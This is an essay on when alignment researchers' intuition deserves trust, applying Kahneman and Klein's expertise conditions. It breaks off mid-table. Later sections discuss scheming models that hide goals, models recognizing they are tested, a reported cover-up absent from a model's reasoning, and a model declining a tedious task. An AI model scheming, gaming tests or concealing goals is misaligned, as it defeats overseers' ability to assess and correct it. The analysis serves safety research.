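# When to trust alignment researchers' intuition: Kahneman and Klein's conditions applied to research judgment

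## Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition

Alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a given system does. They run experiments on AI models, look for deception or hidden goals in the models' behavior, and advise on whether a model is safe enough to release.

Much of alignment research depends on judgments that researchers can't fully justify when they make them. Researchers regularly have to choose projects, design experiments, predict results, interpret a model's behavior (such as whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie), and judge how safe a model is overall. Experienced researchers often have a firm opinion on one of these before they have an argument for it, and their colleagues have to decide whether to act on it. Psychologists were debating the general question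 of when to trust expert intuition long before language models existed.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an expert's intuition deserves trust where the environment has stable patterns and the expert has had a proper chance to learn them. They use "intuition" to mean a judgment that comes to mind on its own, without awareness of the cues behind it. In their view, the expert's confidence is no substitute for checking the two conditions. Their cases were firefighters, nurses, stock pickers and clinical psychologists, so anyone who applies the conditions to alignment research has to work out how they carry over.

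### A critic and a defender of intuition

Kahneman came to expert intuition as a skeptic. In 1955, while serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict how the man would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Even then the feeling did not fade, and he named it the illusion of validity.

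Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, in 1969, tested a group much closer to AI researchers. They asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want in various realistic experiments. The respondents followed their intuitions, ignored rules they certainly knew, and chose badly. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers compute sample sizes rather than rely on intuition.

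Klein led a rival school, naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experienced people doing their actual jobs and are mostly impressed by them. He and Kahneman began working together in 2004. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, Kahneman recalled that he invited Klein to look for the boundary between intuition's marvels and its flaws, that the paper took six or seven years, and that both men had to overcome objections from their own "tribes". They subtitled it "A Failure to Disagree", but Kahneman said in the lecture that they "did not really agree". Klein, in *Conversations With Kahneman*, written after Kahneman's death in 2024, called the subtitle somewhat misleading because they had disagreed all the time. They did agree on where the boundary lies. Their conditions are more interesting than the usual compromise because each author had reason to resist them. Klein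 had to accept that some experienced professionals have no skill worth consulting, and Kahneman had to accept that some hunches are knowledge.

### Recognition on the fire ground

Klein's work on intuition began with a US Army contract to study how people make life-and-death decisions in seconds. His team studied fire commanders. In *Insight*, Klein (2011) described a practice interview with a captain who could not think of any decision he had ever made. The captain said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see the manual, he said the procedures weren't written down.

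Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points in these incidents, moments when the commander could have done something else. At 127 of them, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and did what that type calls for, without considering an alternative. Commanders compared options at only 18 points, 8 of which came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was outside anyone's experience. They had to invent a course of action at the remaining 11.

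The team used this to build the recognition-primed decision model, which has two stages. The commander first matches the scene to a stored pattern, and from the match recognizes at once which cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic, and a plausible action. The commander then imagines carrying out that action, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in the simulation, the commander carries it out. If it has a flaw, the commander modifies it, and moves to the next most plausible action only if the flaw can't be fixed. The commander doesn't compare options side by side at either stage.

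Experts who recognize a pattern expect certain things to happen, and a violated expectation warns them that something is wrong. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back, but the water had too little effect. The house was growing very hot and, oddly, very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues inferred that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and that he had reacted to a mismatch among them.

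Mental simulation can fail too. Klein describes a commander who had to rescue a semiconscious woman from the struts of a highway sign. He imagined ways of lifting her one at a time and rejected each, until he thought of using a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. He could see no problem with it. But ladder belts are made to fit a large person in a thick coat, and she began to slide through. A ladder crew on the road below caught her, though he had sent them there mainly to get them out of his way.

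All this is good evidence about how experienced people decide under pressure, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues said explicitly that they were studying how the officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. They found errors of judgment in some of the incidents, and they relied on the officers' own memories, which in a few cases were more than five years old.

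The theory behind the model came from research on chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board at sight, which is why strong moves seem to come to mind on their own. In 1992, Simon generalized this to intuition as a whole. He wrote that a cue in the situation gives access to information in memory, which provides the answer, and that intuition is therefore "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman and Klein both adopt this definition, partly because it makes intuition less mysterious. A nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

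Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Through structured interviews about particular cases (a method called cognitive task analysis), the researchers identified a set of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, which were then used in a training program for new nurses. This case supports trusting intuition more strongly than the firefighting cases do, because blood tests could show when the nurses were wrong and because the researchers found real cues behind the nurses' intuition.

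### Validity and the opportunity to learn

If skilled intuition is recognition, the two conditions for trusting it are that there is something to recognize and that the expert has learned it.

Kahneman and Klein call an environment high-validity when objectively identifiable cues have stable relationships with later events or with the outcomes of possible actions. The cues must exist, but the expert need not be able to name them, just as a small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain the difference. Medicine and firefighting offer fairly high validity. A building about to collapse, for example, very probably gives early signs. Kahneman and Klein put the validity of picking individual stocks at close to zero, because if public information did predict a share's future value, buyers would already have bid the price up to match. They place long-range political forecasts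 at zero as well.

A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker involves a lot of chance, but Kahneman and Klein count it as a high-validity environment because the better bets reliably improve a player's prospects, even though any one of them can lose. They consider warfare similar. So people may be able to learn skill in a field even if its experts are often wrong.

The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, by which they mean prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. (Kahneman's lecture mentions three conditions, but the only difference seems to be whether practice and feedback are counted separately.) How much practice is needed depends on the task. A chess master needs something like 10,000 hours, while a child needs far less to learn to tell dogs from cats. The opportunity to learn can be missing even where validity is high. For example, a burning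 skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding surely obeys regularities, but a veteran fire commander who faces one has never had a chance to learn them.

Feedback can also be fast and plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term "wicked environment" for a setting where misleading feedback teaches people wrong intuitions. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he suspected. Each case seemed to quickly and clearly confirm his intuition, which made him more confident and more dangerous. Anyone who cites a long record of confirmed hunches therefore has to show that the hunches didn't influence the confirmations.

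### Experts at some tasks and not at others

The two conditions sort professions well. James Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992) reviewed the evidence on expert performance. It found that experience had produced real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts, but not in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Shanteau argued that this split explained why psychologists disagreed about experts. Researchers who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, while those who admired them had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. He listed predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback among the things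 that contribute to competence, and added that it helps if the thing being judged does not change.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and can't clearly sense where their skill ends. They think this is the norm. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced, even though the two questions feel the same.

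Kahneman thought that fractionation explains much professional overconfidence. An analyst who knows a company or a conflict well gets ample feedback on short-term judgments, which justifies some confidence in them. Long-term judgments draw on the same knowledge and feel the same to the analyst, but feedback on them is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this overconfidence. He observed that structural engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they work with standard methods and clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes.

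In alignment research, therefore, whether to trust someone's judgment depends on the task. A researcher may predict experimental results well but be no better than a non-expert at judging whether a model is safe, and both the researcher and an admiring colleague might not notice that the task has changed.

### Confidence is a poor guide

We could rely on experts' reports of how sure they are if those reports were well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matched the share of judgments that prove right. A well-calibrated person who says "80 percent" on a hundred occasions is right on about eighty of them.

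Kahneman and Klein don't think a feeling of confidence is a reliable sign that an intuition is sound. Confidence tracks how consistent the available information is, and information can be consistent even when it is weak or redundant. Unskilled intuitions also come to mind the same way skilled ones do, quickly and without alternatives. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, people tend to think of ten cents first. The right answer is five cents, as a quick check would show, yet about half the students at universities like MIT and Princeton got it wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective ones. In another example, people are told that Julie, a graduating senior, read fluently at four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of a figure about as impressive as reading at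 four. They have answered the easier question of how impressive her early reading was, without noticing the substitution.

Kahneman and Klein note that experts are often good at sensing when something in front of them is wrong, as the officer in the burning house did, but bad at sensing when their own judgment is wrong. An expert's alarm about a case therefore deserves more attention than the same expert's assurance that a verdict is sound.

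### Where simple formulas do better

The skeptics' strongest evidence came from studies that compared human forecasts with simple statistical formulas. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these studies, mostly of forecasts by clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost all of them, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Half a century later William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in 65.

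Lewis Goldberg's experiment of 1970 shows what goes wrong. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, drawing on 861 patients whose diagnosis others had settled independently. The test has 11 scales. For each clinician Goldberg estimated by regression how much weight that person gave to each scale, which amounts to writing the clinician's verdict as

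w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e,

where the x's are a patient's scores, the w's are the clinician's habitual weights, and e is whatever is left over. Then he gave both the clinician and the formula, without the e, a fresh set of cases. The formula almost always beat the person it was a copy of. It contained no psychiatric knowledge beyond the clinician's own. All it lacked was the leftover term, so that term must have been mostly noise: the clinicians were applying a decent policy inconsistently.

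Kahneman and Klein resist the conclusion that people are inept. Nobody in these studies caught clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had found. Where strong and simple cues exist, people find them, given experience and quick feedback. Formulas win where cues are weak, because statistics can detect a faint regularity and a formula applies it the same way each time, and even then the formulas are often wrong. (They also win at the opposite extreme, in work so predictable that a lapse of attention is the main danger, such as running an airport shuttle train.)

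Klein's school often stresses that replacing an expert with an algorithm requires certain conditions: confidence that the list of variables is adequate, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and circumstances that won't soon change. A loan office meets all of these conditions, but a research group deciding what to work on next meets hardly any, so finding that its intuition is poor would not by itself provide a better way to decide.

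### What the conditions leave open

The conditions are necessary for skilled intuition, but meeting them does not guarantee that a particular person will develop it. Talent also matters, as not every devoted chess player becomes a grandmaster. Long exposure is not always enough either. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but many were still swayed by how a player looked.

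Validity can also be hard to establish, and the 2009 paper is most open to criticism on this point. Its main evidence on political forecasting was Philip Tetlock's long study, published in 2005, of predictions by experts in politics and economics. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts did no better at long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers, and they infer that the environment is at fault because history is too complex for anyone to forecast. This reasoning risks being circular, because it uses the experts' failure as evidence of low validity and then uses low validity to explain the failure. Kahneman and Klein also argue separately that if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no one could say how. But this thought experiment shows only that some large events are unforeseeable,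 not that all of them are.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) confirm that experts in Tetlock's 2005 project struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields. But they dispute others' reading of the project as showing that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because its main questions ran no further than that and it presented no data on longer horizons. The 2023 paper provides such data, from a few questions Tetlock had also asked in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. These questions had horizons of up to 25 years, and their outcomes were known by 2022.

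The team scored these forecasts by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, reports that specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, the specialists had no such advantage, and both groups' scores dropped from 0.86 to 0.75 as the horizon lengthened.

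Poast (2023), in *Prediction in International Relations Is Hard, Sometimes*, took the result as a sign that expertise is overrated, since it failed to improve accuracy on more than half of the questions. Daniel Treisman proposed that expertise helps where causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone already knows them. Building a bomb, for example, takes a known set of means and motives, while borders move for many local reasons. Tetlock and colleagues find Treisman's explanation persuasive. It is close to Kahneman and Klein's own principle but corrects how they applied it, because "long-range political forecasting" is too broad a category to have a single level of validity. The same caution surely applies to "alignment research".

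The study provides only limited evidence. Its samples were small and its measure of expertise was crude. The researchers also chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and only three of the countries in question (India, Pakistan and North Korea) acquired nuclear weapons. Nor does the study directly test intuition, since forecasters may have reached their numbers through deliberate reasoning. Still, the proliferation specialists had never received feedback on a 25-year forecast before making these, which suggests that knowledge gained elsewhere can sometimes substitute for practice at the task itself.

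Other evidence is more indirect. Researchers have largely adopted the conditions. For example, *Expertise in Decision Making*, a handbook chapter by Larrick and Feiler, builds on them to explain when experience turns into expertise. The results of a 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*, fit the account reasonably well. Differences in practice explained 26 percent of the variation in performance in games, where rules are fixed and feedback is immediate, but only 4 percent in education, though games and education differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap.

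Kahneman and Klein never agreed about environments that have some structure but not much. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein said that most corporate decisions fall short of high validity but are far from hopeless, so executives should treat a gut feeling as important data and examine it deliberately, but never act on it alone. Kahneman was warier. He would trust an expert's intuition about things the expert had dealt with many times, such as a surgeon's about a common operation, and he trusted it less the more unusual the problem was.

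## The case that hands-on alignment work trains sound intuition

Many alignment researchers believe their best colleagues' intuition deserves the kind of trust Kahneman would give a surgeon's. They call this skill research taste. *Research Taste* (2025), a glossary entry on LessWrong, where alignment researchers post much of their work, defines it as the intuition that guides people toward productive lines of inquiry. The fullest case for it comes from researchers who train newcomers. Their practical advice contains an argument that alignment work can meet Kahneman and Klein's two conditions.

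### Taste as a trained network

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and mentors newcomers through MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. He thinks talent helps, but that researchers mostly learn taste, much as a neural network learns. Their intuition starts out poor because they have little data, and it improves as they see more research decisions and how those turned out. In *How I think about my research process* (2025), Nanda recommends "trying things, making predictions, seeing what you get right or wrong", and then doing it again.

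Nanda applies the word "taste" to every ambiguous decision in a project, including which problem to take on, which odd result to investigate and which experiment would settle a question. Taste in his sense includes intuition as Kahneman and Klein define it, but also explicit knowledge of how models work, a view of what the field needs, and enough conviction to get through setbacks. So a researcher with good taste can often give reasons for a decision.

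The intuitive part feels to him like excitement, boredom or unease. Unexpected structure in the data excites him. A badly designed experiment leaves him uneasy, because he keeps thinking of other explanations for its result. He says that his intuitive recommendations work out reasonably often, and that experienced researchers are often superb at this, though not infallible. He gives no count of hits and misses, so the only evidence here is his own testimony.

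His unease is much like the fire officer's alarm in the burning house, and Kahneman and Klein would take it more seriously than his excitement. Nanda seems to agree, since he warns newcomers that an exciting result is more likely to be false than a dull one because most true results aren't exciting. Excitement may still help researchers choose what to investigate next, as long as they don't treat it as evidence of what they will find.

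Nanda sorts research skills by how long feedback takes. Feedback on tactical judgments, such as how to design an experiment or read a plot, comes within minutes to days, while feedback on strategic judgments, such as which problem to work on, takes months or even years. He expects people to learn tactical skills much faster and tells them not to worry when their strategic judgment lags.

The fast and slow skills overlap. Nanda lists interpreting a single experiment among the fast skills, but noticing that a result doesn't support the claim among the slow ones. A researcher can learn within an hour that the code ran and the number went up, but take weeks to learn that the number didn't mean what it seemed to.

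### How much feedback fits in a week

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, gives concrete advice on getting feedback quickly in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), which covers experiments on language models' behavior but not interpretability. He tells collaborators to start on an idea by sending 10 to 100 messages to models in an ordinary chat window. If the results look promising, they add worked examples to the prompt, then try sampling many answers and keeping the best. They move on to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, only after trying these methods. Reinforcement learning, which is slower and needs more complicated code, comes last.

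Perez wants experiments that people run often to finish within about 16 hours. A researcher can then start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and build the next one during the day. To stay under that limit, he suggests using smaller models and cutting test sets to 1,000 or even 300 examples.

Someone who keeps to this routine sees five overnight results in a working week, and shorter runs allow more. In a 2024 interview about choosing projects, Perez mentioned fine-tuning runs that take an hour. If preparing and reading each one takes another hour, a researcher can finish four in an eight-hour day and twenty in a week. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic described AI agents that worked on one alignment failure at a time, training a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip per attempt. Anthropic called the human version of this loop slow because a person has to propose each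 method and check that the fix generalizes.

Perez thinks most people can get good at this kind of work in 6 to 18 months. At five results a week and 48 working weeks a year, that comes to between 120 and 360 overnight experiments. Over the same period, someone whose projects last three months each will finish between two and six of them. Practice at experiments therefore outnumbers practice at choosing projects by about sixty to one. (Eighteen months of full-time work is still under 3,000 hours, well short of what a chess master needs, though running experiments may be easier to learn than chess.)

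These counts somewhat overstate how much researchers learn. Five runs of the same experiment with slightly different prompts may teach them little more than one. An overnight run can show whether a method worked and, if the researcher had an expectation, whether it was right, but not whether the question was worth asking.

Perez believes that running many experiments improves more than speed. With volume, he writes, "you get a lot better at figuring out what experiments to run". Nanda lists deciding which experiment to run next among the skills whose feedback takes weeks. Both may be right, because a researcher usually knows by morning whether a run was informative but needs longer to find out whether something else would have been a better use of the week.

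One of Perez's own hunches shows the fast loop at its best. He was building tests of whether models would say they seek power, and contractors were writing the questions in rounds that took about a week each. He had a strong sense that a language model could write them, and on a Friday he told his collaborators he would try it. By the end of the weekend he had hundreds of working tests. This is a single success that he chose to tell, but if the hunch had been wrong, he would have found out by Monday and lost only a weekend.

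### Making the feedback trustworthy

Fast results don't help if the experiment is broken. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), Lawrence Chan urges researchers to spend a few minutes on crude checks before they put hours or weeks into a line of work. Suppose a researcher thinks weaker models get caught doing a secret side task because they mention it in their output. The researcher could quickly search the outputs for phrases like "hidden task" and see whether the models that use them get caught more often.

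Chan's other examples show how easily people can misread a clear score. A model may score zero when asked to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten disks, which looks like a failure of reasoning. Chan shows a response in which Claude Opus 4 declined the task as extremely tedious but demonstrated that it could implement the algorithm. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have learned a false pattern from feedback that was fast and seemed unambiguous. Chan has also worked on research in which someone had accidentally left the model's reasoning switched off.

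Chan had been telling newcomers since 2022 to test their ideas early, with an experiment or a proof that could prove those ideas wrong. His advice drew on a project in which he and his colleagues spent several months trying to use Bayesian neural networks, a technique that impressive-looking papers had made popular, and got nowhere. A colleague later found that many of these algorithms, including theirs, often failed on four-dimensional toy problems. Trying a toy problem at the start might have saved most of that effort. *Common advice #3*, which Chan also wrote in 2026, calls making one's beliefs "pay rent" the most important skill in empirical research. This means holding beliefs that commit you to particular observations, so that you can find out when they are wrong.

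In December 2024, Chan thought his earlier advice had become less necessary because alignment researchers had turned sharply toward experiments, and many questions that were conceptual in 2022 had become empirical. Some people could now get a first answer by pasting a prompt into a chat window. If he is right, alignment research offers much more opportunity to learn than it did a few years ago, and a researcher's early years in the field may have trained intuition less than recent ones.

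### Feedback borrowed from mentors

None of this helps much with choosing problems, which is what Chris Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research, means by taste. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah notes that testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. His exercises partly make up for this by providing worse but far more plentiful feedback.

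In the first exercise, a researcher writes down a list of ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. Olah calls this a "cheap proxy". The mentor predicts how each idea would turn out, based on projects they have seen succeed or fail, and the researcher uses that prediction in place of the outcome.

A student who learns only from a mentor's ratings of ideas can't learn to predict outcomes better than the mentor does. If the ratings correlate at 0.6 with how ideas turn out, a student who learns to reproduce them perfectly also reaches 0.6. A student whose guesses correlate at 0.8 with the ratings, and who knows nothing else about outcomes, reaches only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the ratings have nothing to do with outcomes, the student gets quick, clear and consistent training in the mentor's preferences. The student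 couldn't tell this from the ratings alone, and would probably grow more confident as the two of them came to agree.

Still, a good mentor knows a lot that would take a student years to learn, such as which ideas others have already tried and which experiments never give a clear answer. Discussing disagreements can also reveal the cues behind a mentor's rating, much as the interviews with neonatal nurses did. Nanda suggests that students predict a mentor's answer before asking for it, then find out why they were wrong. Perez likewise thinks the main thing to get from mentorship is a strong mental model of what the mentor would say. According to MATS's *Winter 2026* program page, participants can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. In one such hour, a mentor could rate more ideas than a student could test in a year.

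Two of the researchers whose replies Olah published disagree. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers, though he admitted that this undermines his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed don't get asked for advice. Even so, mentors' ratings are probably least reliable for ideas that go against the field's consensus, and a young field would suffer if it dismissed all of those.

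Olah's second exercise avoids the problem because it uses real outcomes. Researchers who brainstorm seriously have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they pursue, and other people eventually try some of the rest. Olah tells researchers to compare those results with what they expected. The main weakness is that teams publish their successes more readily than their failures, so a researcher who learns this way will overestimate how often ideas work.

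### The argument as premises

Put together, the advice amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Small experiments on language models are cheap, so a researcher can run hundreds of them. This concerns feedback, because it provides the prolonged practice.
2. Results arrive in hours or days, and a careful researcher can tell what they mean. This also concerns feedback.
3. Similar patterns recur from one experiment to the next. This concerns regularity.
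4. People who practice on recurring patterns with good feedback come to recognize them. This is Kahneman and Klein's own account of skill.

If all four hold, experienced researchers should have sound intuitions about experiments. Perez's routine is strong evidence that experiments can be cheap and fast. But researchers need checks like Chan's to tell what the results mean, and they often skip them.

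The researchers mostly assume that patterns recur, though their advice offers some support for this. Chan keeps seeing the same kinds of mistakes in different projects, and Perez tells people to plot results on logarithmic scales because a simple curve, the power law, turns up so often. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the next steps the company's models chose in research sessions with the ones people had chosen. Its best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If models can learn to make these choices well, there must be patterns to learn, unless the scoring favors answers that merely look good.

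But the patterns researchers learn may not last. *Research is exploration* says that taste depreciates because, as the frontier moves, a researcher's rules of thumb get further from the experience that produced them. Perez urges collaborators to play with each new generation of models because so much about it is unexplored. That helps them find projects, but it also suggests that some of their experience with older models has lost value. Scott Emmons, replying to Chan's early advice, warned that improvements on toy problems in deep learning often fail to carry over to real ones, so researchers may learn the wrong patterns from the experiments that are easiest to run.

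### Choosing what to work on

The argument covers tactical judgment much better than strategic judgment, as its proponents admit. Nanda tells beginners to take their first projects from a mentor or extend a published paper, because learning to generate good ideas takes so long. He also says that people usually become convinced of their ideas well before those ideas are good. In *My research process* (2025), he writes that insufficient skepticism "just feels like doing research."

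When the interviewer suggested that his style might depend on having good intuitions about alignment, Perez answered that he didn't think his were "particularly strong or great". He said you almost can't get empirical feedback on some questions, such as which kind of dangerous model would be most worth building to study. One critic of the interview thought his way of choosing projects would reliably produce publications but have almost no impact, because someone else would have done similar work anyway. An overnight experiment couldn't settle that dispute. A person can be excellent at getting experiments to work and still be wrong about which ones matter, and Kahneman and Klein would expect this kind of fractionated expertise.

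Some researchers seem to have good strategic taste, and *Contributing to technical research in the AI safety end game* (2026) argues that Owain Evans is one of them. His group helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it misbehave much more widely. Work he mentored, published in December 2025, produced a method that led to a new tool. Within months, Anthropic was using that tool to examine its Claude Mythos model and found signs of a cover-up that were absent from the model's written reasoning. The post argues that other researchers should try to reverse-engineer Evans's taste, though it accepts that developing such taste takes years. Evans looks for results clear enough to state in one or two sentences with few caveats.

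This is better evidence than a reputation, because other people found the work useful. But the post selected Evans after he had succeeded, and it doesn't count the projects that went nowhere. According to the post, he also used fellowship programs to bring talented people to his problems, and some of them later joined the laboratories that took up the work. Their skill and connections may have helped the projects as much as his choice of projects did.

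## The case that alignment research lacks the feedback intuition needs

A researcher can learn overnight whether a method worked, but not whether a future model will turn against its developers. Several researchers think this lack of feedback undermines intuition about the most important questions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make the argument in the most detail. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), examines the plan to have AI agents take over alignment research. They fear that everyone could become convinced that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. They say human researchers make the same kinds of errors, but AI agents' errors would be harder to catch.

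They cite Kahneman and Klein only once, for the claim that science corrects its errors less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify. That claim is about whole fields, while the 2009 paper was about individual judges. But the paper's second condition, an adequate opportunity to learn, matters at almost every step of their argument.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew in 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

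Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can recognize a picture of a bus, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, where people's judgment of whether an answer is correct is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers helps when their mistakes are random, because the mistakes tend to cancel out, but when reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more only makes everyone more confident.

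Crisp tasks often have fuzzy ones inside them. Someone who tests a model by trying to provoke bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the scenario, how to interpret what the model did and what to report. Jacob Pfau, one of the four authors, similarly commented on Leike's blog that even writing a codebase takes dozens of small judgments, such as what to plot. Leike replied that most of these arguably don't matter much. Even if so, someone still has to pick out the few that do, which is another fuzzy task.

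### Why the true signal is out of reach

People who make models more capable get quick feedback. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. In alignment, the equivalent signal would be whether a deployed model does something harmful that nobody intended. Developers can wait for that signal when the model is weak, but waiting is too dangerous when the model could do catastrophic harm.

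Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes a tradeoff between direct feedback and safe feedback. The most direct way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not hold in people. Capabilities research has a fairly smooth range of options between such extremes. A company that wanted an AI to make money could train it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and then on the value of a whole business. The risks grow with each stage, but an irresponsible company might get some useful feedback even from the last.

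Griffin suspects that alignment has no comparable middle ground. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), observe the catastrophe and then adjust the model. The safe alternative, rewarding research that looks good to human evaluators, may teach the wrong thing. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* added that capabilities researchers can always fall back on an objective measure such as revenue, while alignment researchers have only human judgment, which may be faulty.

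Bowkis and colleagues cite Griffin's note when they write that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops needed for error correction. Griffin is more tentative, writing that alignment "might not have" such feedback and treating the prospects of automated alignment research as dependent on whether it does. Much of the disagreement below is about whether alignment lacks this feedback.

### From a test score to a verdict on safety

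Since researchers can't observe what they care about, they measure proxies for it. They test whether a model answers honestly, deliberately train small models to misbehave and study them, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and try out safety methods on weaker models. These methods often produce clear results, but it is less clear what the results imply about the model that people will actually use.

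Suppose a model gives honest answers to 98 percent of the questions on a test. It may be honest, the test may contain few questions where lying would benefit the model, or the model may have recognized that it was probably being tested. A researcher who has run many such tests may become good at predicting scores without getting better at telling these explanations apart, because the scores don't show which one is right.

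Someone must then combine all the proxies into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It could come from a formal report or one person's judgment. They note that researchers could also make it implicitly, through staff surveys like the one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. If so, intuition could already be contributing to release decisions.

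People have little chance to calibrate their estimates of disaster risk through experience. Suppose one researcher thinks each new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and another thinks the chance is 10 percent. If ten models come out without a disaster, the probability of that outcome was 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, by the first estimate and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, by the second. The outcome is only about 2.3 times as likely under the first estimate, which is weak evidence for choosing between two estimates that differ fivefold.

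The record could also mislead. A model that hid its goals would look just like a safe one until it could act on them. Each uneventful release would make the optimist more confident, and the first clear sign of the error might be a disaster. In that case, overall safety assessment would be a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, like the typhoid ward, except that the experience would create false reassurance instead of false alarm.

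### Ten studies that share one assumption

Researchers could get every study right and still reach a badly wrong verdict by combining them incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a model isn't scheming. The papers may all rely on the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants behave like people. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail together.

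A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a safe model passes every study. A scheming model passes a study half the time if the study's main assumption is true, and always passes if the assumption is false. Each assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false, whether or not the model is scheming. A schemer's chance of passing any single study is therefore

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

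Now suppose that researchers thought at the outset that there was a 20 percent chance the model was scheming, and that it passes all ten studies. The result depends on whether the studies share their assumption:

| | Chance that a schemer passes all ten | Chance that this model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
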